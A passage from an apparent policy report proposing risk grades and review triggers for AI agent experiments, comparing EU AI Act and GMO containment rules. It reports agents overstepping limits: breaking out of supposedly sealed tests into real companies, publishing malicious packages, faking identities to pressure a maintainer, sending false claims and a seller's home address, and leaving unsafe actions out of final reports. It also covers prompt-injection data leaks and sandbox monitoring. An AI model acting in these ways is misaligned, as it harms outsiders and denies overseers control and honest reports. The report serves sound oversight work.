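Severity is harder to grade. Shambaugh thinks the attack on him was ineffective, but he was unusually well prepared, because he already knew the author was an AI and had time to publish a detailed reply. He expects that the same attack would work on the right person today. The worst case is serious, since someone could lose a job if an employer searches for their name and finds a false accusation.

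The operator ran the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts, so it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. These precautions didn't protect other people from what the agent posted on its public blog. The blog doesn't seem to have needed to be public. The operator says its purpose was to show what the agent was doing without the need for messages, which a private page would have done equally well. Daily checks would probably have come too late, since the agent published the attack 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity.

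The Reddit persuasion experiment belongs close to this case. *How Far Did They Go?* counts 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, some of them tailored to a user's age, gender or politics as inferred from earlier posts. The comments are R4, and the forum's membership puts the potential reach at the top level. The people who replied were at level 4, but silent readers who never heard about the experiment were at level 5, so the grade is 5. According to the paper's abstract, a backlash halted the experiment, but the paper's timeline shows that the researchers told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, so the objections came too late to protect anyone.

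### Messaging

Shapira's laboratory study includes a good example of messaging that deserves a low grade. The team gave its agents the names of other researchers in the lab and told them to send each one a greeting. Everyone in the wider study took part voluntarily. The messages were irreversible, but they went to a small group of people who knew about the agents and could say no.

The study shows that messaging graded as low-risk can become riskier in practice. The agents had to find the researchers' addresses themselves and sometimes failed, so a greeting could have gone to a stranger with a similar name. When the team told an agent to check its e-mail and respond when appropriate, it repeatedly answered messages it had already answered. A team can prevent the first problem with a fixed list of recipients and the second with a limit on replies to each person.

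AI Village, a project in which agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and e-mail accounts, is an example of messaging that grades high. In autumn 2025, its Claude agents tried to send about 300 e-mails to charities and games journalists to promote things they had made. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most of the e-mails contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached anybody, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

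The false claims also involved Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity that was not a recipient. Heifer had declined to work with the agents on a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits. The agents then told other charities that Heifer had validated the tool and, in some messages, that Heifer was using it. Heifer had no say in this, which puts it at level 5 even though the agents had written to it earlier.

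In the week of Christmas 2025, the organisers gave the agents a new goal, to do as many random acts of kindness as they could, counting only those that recipients confirmed they appreciated. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that the agents sent hundreds of thank-you e-mails to programmers and teachers, and that one agent had counted 157 acts of kindness by Christmas Day. Two well-known programmers complained, including Guido van Rossum, who created Python and replied only "Stop." This account comes from a summary written by a language model, which carries a warning about possible errors.

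A third, Rob Pike, who helped create the Go language, was publicly furious. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the message to Pike from the project's own logs, so it is the best-documented of the messages. The agent got Pike's email address by adding a few characters to the web address of one of his code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This trick can reveal an address even if the user has hidden it. Pike had therefore not invited such a message.

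On 26 December the organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited e-mail, and then also not to propose code changes or comment on GitHub. Adam Binksmith, a co-founder of the project, wrote that they probably should have given the first instruction when the agents began writing to charities. He also thought the e-mails had wasted very little of anyone's time.

Binksmith may well be right about the time, since a thank-you note takes seconds to delete. By itself, the note would be graded slight in severity and level 4. But the same agents with the same mailboxes had sent false claims to charities a few weeks earlier, so the set-up allowed worse. A charity that believed the claims could have spent days on a useless tool, which is a serious harm. The goal was also a warning sign, because an agent that needs strangers to confirm their appreciation has to contact them. A reviewer could have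 seen that before the first e-mail.

The new instruction does not lower the grade much, because the agents could still send e-mail and only the wording of a prompt restrained them. Willison first thought the organisers should have switched off the agents' e-mail accounts instead, but then realised that an agent with an open browser could sign up for another.

In autumn 2026, an AI agent put somebody at risk through one private conversation. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*, the agent agreed a sale, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, told him that Robb was there, all without Robb's knowledge. Robb had chosen "always allow" when he connected the agent to his account, which contained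 his pickup address, but had assumed that it would still ask before accepting an offer.

Robb and the buyer made amends, so the actual harm was a fright. But the set-up would have worked the same way for a seller who was hiding from somebody, and Robb made a similar point about more vulnerable people. The incident reached a handful of people. Robb was the operator, at level 0. The buyer was at level 4 because he dealt with what looked like Robb's own account and didn't know about the agent. Anyone who shared a home with the seller in such a case would be at level 5.

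### Spending

Whether an agent's payment is reversible depends mostly on how it pays. The exact rules differ between countries and banks, but the order is fairly stable:

- With a credit card, the buyer can usually ask the bank to reverse the payment if the goods don't arrive or aren't as described. The right lasts for a limited time, often a few months. It doesn't cover a purchase that was simply a bad idea, since the operator allowed the agent to use the card, and then the shop's returns policy decides. Most card purchases from a shop that accepts returns are R2, or compensable.
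- With a bank transfer, the bank often can't take the money back without the recipient's agreement once it has arrived. A mistaken transfer is R3, unless the recipient has agreed beforehand to return it.
- With cryptocurrency, there is usually no bank that could reverse a confirmed payment. Only the recipient can send the money back, and the sender may not know who that is. This is R4.

The same £400 deposit for the concert could therefore fall into any of three classes. Paying by card is safest for the team but not always for the hall, because when a bank reverses a card payment, the money normally comes from the seller, often with a fee on top. If the team had the payment reversed to escape a booking that its agent had made properly, the hall owner would bear the loss, and the payment would no longer count as compensable.

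A spending cap firmly limits the money that can leave the account. Suppose the concert agent has a card with £500 on it and books five halls, each for a £100 deposit and a further £900 on the night. The team can lose no more than £500 through the card, but the agent has promised another £4,500. The team needs only one hall, and the owners of the remaining four have turned away other customers. An agent that agrees terms by e-mail and pays no deposits could do the same to fifty halls without spending anything.

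Whether such a promise binds the university is a legal question that probably depends on what the hall owner could reasonably believe about the agent's authority. Either way, the hall owner may lose that evening's booking. A cap can make this worse, because the card may stop working after the agent has made a promise but before it has paid. Robb ran into the same gap as a seller. His agent committed him to a sale, and a cap would have changed nothing because no money left his account. For another item, the agent suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set.

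Project Vend shows how to keep real spending at a low grade. Anthropic ran the experiment in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. For about a month, a Claude model managed a small shop in Anthropic's office, choosing the stock, setting the prices and talking to customers. It did badly, selling metal cubes at a loss, letting staff talk it into discounts, and for a while telling customers to pay into an account it had made up.

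The losses were real but small, and they fell mostly on the people running the experiment. The shop had a fixed starting balance. Its customers were employees who knew an AI was in charge and who could buy their snacks elsewhere, which puts them at level 3. The agent's e-mail tool could not send real e-mails, and Andon Labs staff played the wholesaler, so no outside supplier received an order or could be misled. The invented account was the exception, because money sent there might have gone to a stranger, and a cap on the shop's own spending would not have prevented that.

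In the second phase of the project, which Anthropic described in December 2025, an employee suggested a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agents running the shop were in favour until somebody pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The contract would have required no payment when it was signed, so a limit on payments would not have stopped it.

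Teams can limit what an agent promises as well as what it spends. The concert team could allow its agent only one open booking at a time and require it to state in every message that nothing is agreed until a named person confirms it. The hall owner then knows not to turn other customers away yet. This slows the agent, and the team may lose the hall to a quicker customer, but for a concert that is a minor loss.

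### Running code on outside machines

A rented server can be one of the safest places to run an agent, even though the operator doesn't own it. In Shapira's study, each agent could run any command on its own isolated virtual machine, rented from a hosting company. On a personal computer, the same software would by default have had access to all the owner's files and passwords.

One agent did do damage after a researcher who was not its owner told it a secret (a made-up password) and then pressed it to delete the e-mail containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting e-mail, so it reset its whole mail set-up, with the researcher's approval but not the owner's, and lost access to its mailbox. This harmed the owner, who had agreed to the experiment. If a team saves a copy of such a machine beforehand and the machine can't contact anything else, damage to its files is R1 and at level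 0.

The grade for running code rises sharply if the machine can connect to other machines. An agent that runs code on a computer without its owner's permission is at level 5, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. An agent can also run code on strangers' machines without breaking in, by publishing a package that people install.

Shambaugh puts Matplotlib's downloads at about 130 million a month, or roughly 180,000 an hour. If an agent could publish a new version by itself, and nobody noticed a fault for two hours, about 360,000 downloads would contain it. Many downloads are automatic, but even if only one in thirty corresponded to a person, the fault would reach 12,000 people. MJ Rathbun could only propose a change, and a maintainer had to accept it before anyone could install it. For access of this kind, whether an agent can publish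 or only propose matters more than anything about the code.

A new package under an unknown name will usually have few users, but the high case assumes that many strangers install it. Like the package in the concert example, it stays on their machines after the team takes it down, and a faulty one may have deleted files or exposed passwords by then, so it is R4. The people who install it chose to, probably without knowing that an agent wrote it, and are at level 4. Customers of a business that uses it are at level 5.

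### Where the criteria pull apart

Grading by one criterion can mislead badly. The AI Village e-mails reached hundreds of people and Robb's keyboard sale reached a handful, so a trigger based on reach would flag the thank-you notes and miss the home address. A private message to one person can put a life at risk, even when it is exactly the kind of message the team wanted the agent to send. Suppose a drummer in the concert band has moved house to escape a violent former partner, and the agent answers a fan's friendly enquiry with the time and place of the next rehearsal. That reply could lead to her being killed.

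Grading by reversibility gives the right result for this message, R4, but only because it gives R4 to every message, including a greeting to a willing colleague. In posting and messaging, consent, reach and severity separate the low cases from the high ones, and reversibility adds little. Reversibility is much more useful for separating low cases from high ones in payments. No single criterion is best for all five kinds of access.

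Reach and severity are also not independent when a post is about a named person, because an accusation does that person more harm as more people read it. The number of readers then reflects how badly that person is harmed more than how many people are harmed. Separate grades are still useful, because a post about nobody in particular can have just as many readers and do little harm.

Severity is the hardest of these grades to assign before an experiment, because it depends on what the agent will say. But a team can list the most sensitive information the agent will hold and the most important decision it can make for somebody else. Robb's agent could give away his address only because the address was in the account. If he had left it out, the agent could still have agreed a sale and asked him where to meet, and that one message could have done much less harm. The concert team could also give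 its agent the hall's address and leave out the band's rehearsal schedule.

### Proposed profiles

The grades below are this report's proposal, and no institution uses them. Each grade applies to the set-up as described, run for a few days. Severity means the worst harm to one person that is reasonably foreseeable from the set-up, and the consent column gives the highest level that applies to anyone affected.

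| Access | Case | Reversibility | Reach | Consent | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing, low | Public pages at a reader's pace, no private data | R0 | Up to 10 | 0 | Slight |
| Browsing, high | Heavy load on a small site whose owner has banned crawlers | R3 | Up to 1,000 | 5 | Serious |
| Posting, low | Labelled post in a closed test forum | R4 | Up to 100 | 1 | Slight |
| Posting, high | Undisclosed persuasion in a large public forum | R4 | More than 10,000 | 5 | Serious |
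| Posting, high | Public blog on which the agent can attack a named person | R4 | More than 10,000 | 5 | Grave |
| Messaging, low | Mail to twenty consenting testers, fixed list | R4 | Up to 100 | 1 | Slight |
| Messaging, high | Unsolicited mail to strangers, no private data | R4 | Up to 1,000 | 5 | Serious |
| Messaging, high | Private messages from an agent that knows a home address | R4 | Up to 10 | 5 | Grave |
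| Spending, low | Small card purchases from a shop that accepts returns | R2 | Up to 10 | 3 | Slight |
| Spending, high | Cryptocurrency payments and unconfirmed agreements with strangers | R4 | Up to 100 | 5 | Serious |
| Code, low | Isolated rented server with a saved copy | R1 | Up to 10 | 0 | Slight |
| Code, high | Published package that strangers install | R4 | More than 10,000 | 5 | Grave |

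## When an agent can do more than its permissions list says

A team grading an experiment usually starts from the agent's permissions list, which sets out the tools, accounts and spending limits the team gave it. Even an accurate list can lead to the wrong grade, because what matters to outsiders is the agent's *reachable access*, meaning everything it could do. An AI Village agent with an open browser, for example, could have signed up for a new e-mail account.

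An agent's actual access can exceed its permissions list for two main reasons. Tools that are harmless separately can do harm together, and a barrier the team relies on can fail or turn out never to have existed.

### Tools that are harmless separately

Suppose the concert agent can read the team's mailbox and open web pages. Neither action changes anything, so both are R0 (no effect). But opening a page also sends the requested web address to the site's owner, and that address can contain almost any text. If a stranger's e-mail contains hidden instructions, the agent could send the drummer's new home address to the stranger's website, a disclosure graded R4 (irreversible).

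Waghmare and Sufi wrote a rule for such cases, called a session guard. Once the agent has read any data, the guard assigns R4 to every later call that could send data outside, unless the operator has approved all the destinations beforehand. This is the rule that covered all 29 harmful actions in the replay described earlier. The replay used 2,158 recorded runs, 1,046 from AgentDojo and 1,112 from a benchmark of simulated customer service. They worked out where each rule would have paused the agent to ask a person, without running the agent again.

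Attackers achieved their goal in 47 of the runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action in 29 of those. The table divides the 29 by kind of task and compares the guard with the simpler rule that only separates reading from writing.

| Kind of task | Harmful actions | Read/write rule | Session guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Office work | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Slack, a workplace chat service | 14 | 3 | 14 |
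| Total | 29 | 18 | 29 |

The guard's 11 extra cases all depend on treating a web visit as a possible leak, and they all come from the Slack tasks. The simpler rule did just as well on banking and office work, so the result is much narrower than "29 out of 29" suggests. A perfect score on 29 runs would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10% even if the runs were independent, and they aren't quite, because AgentDojo reuses its attacks. The replay is still some evidence that a rule for agents with a browser shouldn't treat opening a page as harmless, and the guard added only nine approval requests across 1,209 runs without an attack.

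A guard can respond to the order of an agent's actions, but a review trigger applies before the first action, when nobody knows the order. I propose assuming the worst order, so an agent that can read anything private and send anything outside should get the same grade as one that sends private data outside. To check for this combination, a team can mark every tool that reads private data and every tool that sends data out, then see whether it has used both marks. With ten tools, this saves the team from examining 45 pairs.

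Approving destinations in advance can lower the grade, but only if strangers can't read what the agent writes there. A hall's booking form is fairly safe, but GitHub isn't, because an agent can post there in public.

Agents can also exceed their permissions when nobody is attacking them. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file, and simulated everyday faults, such as a missing file or a web page that wouldn't load. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with a fault, the agent did something unsafe, of medium or high severity, such as searching unrelated parts of the computer. In one run, an agent lacked permission to open a file that contained a secret value. It never opened the file, but it found the value elsewhere on the machine and gave it to the user. It also exposed the researchers' own OpenAI key. The agents' final reports left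 out about half of the unsafe behaviour, so a team relying on them may not learn what its agent can reach.

### Barriers that failed or were never there

In July and August 2026, two AI companies and a government institute disclosed that agents had acted against outsiders during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, an agent usually tries to break into a simulated computer system so that developers can learn how dangerous a model might be before releasing it. Testers often switch off some safeguards to see what the model can do without them.

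OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that should have had no internet access. They first got online during training on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this at the time. But the managers who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how far the problem went, and testing resumed. From 10 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data and login details. They also got into a customer's application at Modal, another cloud company, and into OpenAI's research systems.

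Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that it later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On 19 July, OpenAI received the alert that led to its own investigation. In the simple model of reach, the time until detection was therefore 54 days, or nearly 1,300 hours, from when the agents first went online.

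Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that the company began after OpenAI's disclosure. In six of the runs, Claude models got into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments.

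In four of the runs, a model broke into a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In a fifth, a model published a malicious package, which 15 real systems ran before the registry removed it about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model then got into more of that company's systems. In the sixth, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The earliest incidents date from April. When Anthropic contacted the organisations in late July, the two that it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

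The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given agents internet access to download tools, so no barrier failed. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one test on seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a real maintainer into approving it. A maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day.

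Agents can also gain access from one another. At OpenAI, agents that should have worked separately left messages for one another and shared login details. At AISI, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. So an agent can also reach whatever other copies have found and can pass on, even if each copy's permissions are narrow.

A case in October shows that moving a test to a copy of a website may not protect the real one. Trajectory Labs, a research company, was studying how agents respond to an impossible task. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, on 20 October, and some posed as Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs found out from the agents' transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning. The two organisations agreed to use a copy of the site, but three days later some agents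 reached the real one again. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data.

From 26 October, Epoch AI agreed to further tests, knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents sent its site over 65,000 requests, but by then Epoch AI had moved from level 4 on the consent scale (a stranger) to level 1 (a consenting participant).

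### Why a sealed experiment gets too low a grade

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests were, on paper, close to the low profile for running code (R1, level 0), so a trigger based on that profile would have let them start without review. But the agents took login details and private data from organisations that had never heard of the tests, which is R4 and level 5.

In the earlier formula for when a review is worth doing, isolation lowers *p*, the probability of a bad outcome, but not *L*, the loss if it happens. The grades correspond to *L* because they describe how bad the effects could be. A team that claims a low grade because its experiment is isolated is relying on its own estimate of *p*, which the trigger is supposed to leave out. This is easy to miss because "no internet access" sounds like a fact about the set-up rather than an estimate.

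However, most sealed experiments seem to stay sealed. Anthropic's six runs were about 1 in every 23,500 it reviewed, and the July cases all came from tests that asked agents to break into something. A student testing a spreadsheet agent on a disconnected laptop is in a very different position, and reviewing every such experiment would waste reviewers' time. But some cases have probably gone unnoticed, since Anthropic found its three only by searching.

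### How to grade an experiment that is supposed to be sealed

One answer is to ignore the barriers and grade the worst access the agent could reach, so that the grade doesn't depend on the team's confidence in them. Taken literally, this gives almost every experiment the top grade, since any computer on a network could in principle reach many others. A more useful version would grade the access the agent would have if any one barrier failed. An agent on a machine with no network connection and no saved passwords would keep its low grade, while an agent behind a single firewall would get the grade for open internet access.

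OpenAI's sealed machines could still connect to a shared internal service for installing software, so a team applying this rule would have had to check what that service could reach. OpenAI has since adopted a similar standard for its network controls, under which one compromised part should not by itself give access to the internet. An instruction shouldn't count as a barrier. Telling Claude models that they had no internet access did not disconnect them, and probably made things worse, because they treated real companies as part of the exercise.

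Another answer is to grant the low grade only if the team provides evidence that the isolation works. Some of this evidence is easy to get. Shortly before the experiment, somebody other than the supplier can try to reach an outside address from inside the agent's machine, and the team can record all outbound traffic during the run. These checks would very likely have caught the problem at Anthropic, where the connection was open. They would not have been enough at OpenAI, which had tested and validated its sandbox (the isolated environment the agents ran in) but didn't know about the flaws that the agents found.

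Monitoring covers part of that gap. OpenAI estimates that its current system, which checks agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably optimistic because OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the incident.

Somebody also has to check the evidence. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining events over 18 days. No review office could do that for every experiment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that such checks are voluntary and that the companies still control much of what outsiders see. Checking is easier at a university, where computing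 staff can usually inspect a research team's machines.

Jha and colleagues show that a small academic team can collect this kind of evidence. At their peer reviewers' request, they audited every outbound connection from the runs in which an agent had behaved unsafely. The agents had most often visited GitHub, Bing and the Internet Archive, and the audit found no unauthorised contact with third parties. These agents had internet access and often behaved unsafely, so the result is a counter-example to the July incidents.

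However, the result was largely due to the set-up. The agents' e-mail tool only simulated sending. In the GPT-5 runs, Jha and colleagues counted 192 cases of medium or high severity in which an agent contacted outsiders, or prepared to, without good reason. If the tool had really sent e-mail, some of those messages would presumably have arrived. The researchers had also copied the ten personal websites used in the tasks, so that any misbehaviour directed at them would affect the copies instead.

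Jha and colleagues took more precautions after an earlier trial run went wrong. An agent looking for a missing page on a researcher's website went on to read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One contained a safety benchmark with requests for help making a biological weapon. OpenAI blocked the account the agent was using, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved. The agent had only read public files, which a permissions list would normally treat as harmless. The team has since released its code with outbound connections off by default.

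The remaining answer is to use the model's capability as the trigger, whatever barriers are in place. OpenAI now has a similar rule for monitoring, which it requires whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. Such a threshold is hard for a team to dispute, and it addresses AISI's admitted mistake of continuing to allow open internet access as models improved. AISI's results also give it some support. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the remaining two, while the other five models took none in 44 runs.

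Capability is a poor guide to which model will do damage. Anthropic found the most serious impact in the runs of Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, and none of the three needed more than basic techniques to break in. Jha and colleagues found unsafe behaviour in every model they tested, including small ones, and only 5 of their 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour became steadily more common as models became more capable. A capability threshold is also partly circular, because developers run many of these tests to find out how capable a new model is.

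The table applies each rule to four of the cases and gives my judgement of whether it would have sent the experiment to review.

| Case | Permissions list alone | Access if one barrier fails | Evidence of isolation | Threshold at GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Anthropic's three organisations | No | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not for Opus 4.7 |
| AISI's 122 runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
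| Trial run by Jha and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All four cases in the table went wrong, so it can't show how many harmless experiments each rule would send to review. Grading by what could happen if one barrier failed catches all four, but it would probably flag more harmless experiments than the other rules would, since many ordinary research machines could reach the internet if a single setting were changed.

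I would therefore start with the grade an agent would get if one barrier failed, and let a team lower it by showing recent evidence of isolation. The most capable models, and tests with safeguards switched off, should be reviewed even with that evidence, because those agents are the most likely to find a flaw that the team's tests missed. Nobody has tried this combination of rules, but under it a student's spreadsheet agent would need only a quick connection test, whereas OpenAI's July tests would have gone to a reviewer despite the validated sandbox.

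The reviewer should also ask whether the agent's task is possible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Trajectory Labs deliberately gave its agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. A team often knows in advance that a task may have no solution, and it can give the agent an acceptable way to stop. This won't prevent every case, because some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

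## Existing review rules that use the same criteria

Several existing laws and research regulations require advance permission for an activity based on whether its effects can be undone, how far they spread, or whether the people affected agreed to them. None of these rules fits AI agents exactly, but parts of each are worth copying.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These include parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Article 7 lets the European Commission add a use to Annex III if it falls within an area already on the list and is at least as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already there.

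To judge the danger, the Commission must consider eleven factors. Four of them bear on who is affected and whether anyone can put things right:

| What the Commission must consider | Closest criterion for agents |
|---|---|
| How intense the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall mainly on one group | Severity and reach, combined |
| Whether people can reasonably opt out of the outcome | Consent |
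| Whether the people affected are vulnerable, or much less powerful than whoever uses the system | None |
| How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome | Reversibility |

The other factors include how independently the system acts, the harm it has already done and its likely benefits. The Act gives no weights or cut-offs, so two officials could agree on every factor and still reach different results. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the July 2026 amendments left Article 7 unchanged.

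A proviso limits the factor on reversibility. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible, and those are the only harms the Commission is assessing. If an AI system wrongly refuses somebody a welfare payment and the refusal infringes a fundamental right, the outcome doesn't count as easily reversible even if the office pays a week later. A company therefore can't keep its product off the list by promising to correct mistakes.

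Part of this proviso would suit agents. A team shouldn't be able to call an action compensable (R2) if it could injure someone, whatever the team offers to do afterwards. The part about fundamental rights would be harder to copy, because a research team often can't tell whether an agent has infringed one.

The full list of factors is a poor model for a review trigger. The Commission uses it to classify categories of products, which can take months, but a trigger has to sort a single experiment quickly. The Commission also has no stake in any one product, so it can weigh benefits more fairly than a team can weigh those of its own study.

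A company with a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, document how it works and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, under the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made the July amendments.

### Testing AI on the public

The Act exempts most research. It doesn't apply to AI systems that somebody develops and uses only for science, or to testing a product before its release. The second exemption stops at the laboratory door, however. A company that tries out an unreleased hiring tool on real applicants has to follow Article 60, which sets these conditions among others:

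- **Approval:** The company gives the national authority a plan that states the purpose, place, duration and population of the test. If the authority hasn't answered within 30 days, the company may start, unless national law doesn't allow approval by silence.
- **Consent:** Participants learn about the test beforehand. They can refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
- **Time:** The test lasts no longer than it needs to and at most six months. The company can extend it by another six if it tells the authority why.
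- **Reversal:** Somebody must be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions effectively.

The company must also report serious incidents and pay for damage as liability law requires, and inspectors can arrive unannounced.

Article 60 comes closer than the other rules discussed here to a review based on all three criteria, but its condition on reversal was designed for AI that advises people. An employer can ignore a tool's recommendation to reject an applicant, but an agent can't take back an e-mail that a hall owner has already read. If a review office applied the condition literally to every action an agent takes, 8 of the 12 access profiles proposed earlier would fail because they are R4, including the one for messages to twenty testers who had agreed to receive them.

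The condition works better if the agent only drafts messages and a person sends them. The agent's output is then a recommendation that the person can disregard. This suits the concert team, which might send thirty enquiries, but not a study of how agents behave when nobody is checking.

The time limit also restricts an agent less than a hiring tool, which can assess only as many people as apply. Ten copies of an agent that each send 30 messages an hour would send about 1.3 million in six months. The testing plan has to describe the population, so an authority could refuse a plan that large. But Article 60 sets no maximum number of people, so a limit on reach has to be a separate rule.

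The Act requires consent only from "subjects", whom it defines as people who participate in the test, so the choir that loses its usual date to the concert agent would have no say. Law enforcement tests are also exempt from the consent requirement where asking for consent would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the subjects, and the company must delete their personal data afterwards. A similar rule could work for agent experiments that would be spoiled by notifying people, if lost time counted as a negative effect. Most experiments that send unsolicited messages would then break the rule, but one in which an agent only reads public posts might not.

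The July amendments widened Article 60, which had covered only the uses in Annex III, to AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests of vehicles, aircraft and machinery. It repeats the conditions on consent and time but leaves out the one on reversal. The EU doesn't explain the omission in its recital on the new article, but it is probably because nobody can undo a car's braking. If so, a strict reversal rule would have prevented tests that lawmakers wanted to allow, so they relied on the remaining safeguards.

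Article 60 is more useful as a model than as protection, because very few agent experiments fall under these rules. Organising a concert isn't a high-risk use, and an agent that a university builds only for research is probably outside the Act altogether.

### Contained use and deliberate release

The main distinction in European law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) is between contained use and deliberate release. The EU's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) defines deliberate release as any intentional introduction of a GMO into the environment without specific measures to limit its contact with people and nature. Work done with such measures in place, as in a sealed laboratory, is contained use. The Belgian information site biosafety.be lists field trials of crops and some clinical trials as examples of deliberate release.

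Anyone planning a release must notify the national authority and get its agreement before starting. The authority's silence never counts as approval, although it can under Article 60 of the AI Act. The EU also requires an assessment of the harm the release could cause, including direct, indirect, immediate and delayed effects.

For contained work with micro-organisms, a separate directive, 2009/41/EC, has four classes:

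| Class | Risk | What the laboratory must do first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Notify the authority once, before using the premises for the first time |
| 2 | Low | Notify the authority of the work; in premises already approved for this class, it can then start at once |
| 3 | Moderate | Get the authority's consent |
| 4 | High | Get the authority's consent |

If it is unclear which class applies, the laboratory must use the stricter protection unless it has enough evidence to justify less. Similarly, under the rule proposed earlier, sealed agent experiments get a lower grade only with evidence that the isolation works.

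The treatment of class 1 is also worth copying. An organisation notifies the authority about its premises once and can then do routine work there without notifying it again. A university could likewise inspect an isolated computing environment once and let teams run low-risk agents in it for, say, a year without separate reviews. Students using spreadsheet agents would hardly notice the rule, and the inspectors would know the environment better than a reviewer who sees only a two-page plan.

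The directive also requires laboratories to report accidents to the authority immediately, so they must report an organism's escape even though it isn't a deliberate release. A similar duty might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' internet access weeks earlier had recognised it as an accident.

Two features of the system don't transfer well to AI agents. Biologists can often assign a class from the species because they have decades of records on which microbes make people ill. New AI models appear every few months, and nobody has comparable records for them. The second difference is that microbes escape through accidents, such as a failed filter or unchanged gloves, whereas OpenAI's agents searched for flaws in their sandbox. Laboratories can therefore plan containment around known failures more than sandbox designers can.

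### Mosquitoes that die out and mosquitoes that spread

The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) divides trials of mosquitoes modified to reduce disease into four phases. Phase 1 takes place in laboratories and phase 2 in confined trials, for example in large outdoor cages. According to GeneConvene's *What is the WHO recommended phased testing pathway for genetically modified mosquitoes?*, phase 3 consists of open releases, in which researchers can measure whether fewer people become ill, and phase 4 is continued monitoring once a health programme uses the mosquitoes. Researchers may have to repeat any of the first three phases before moving on.

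How well the phases work depends on the type of modification. A *self-limiting* modification disappears unless people keep releasing mosquitoes. In April 2021 the company Oxitec began releasing self-limiting males in the Florida Keys, according to Healio's *WHO updates guidance on testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021). The males carry a gene that kills their daughters before they mature. Their sons survive and pass the gene to about half their own offspring, so its frequency falls by half each generation.

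A *self-sustaining* modification can spread without further releases. The best-known kind is a gene drive, which copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one. A mosquito that inherits an ordinary gene from one parent passes it to half its offspring, but it passes a gene drive to nearly all of them. Suppose the copying always works and the gene does the mosquito no harm. If *q* is the share of chromosomes without the drive, the share in the next generation is *q*², because offspring stay drive-free only if they get a drive-free chromosome from both parents. In the table, both kinds of gene start at 1%, with no further releases.

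| Generations after the last release | Self-limiting gene | Ideal gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 8% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 47% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 99% |

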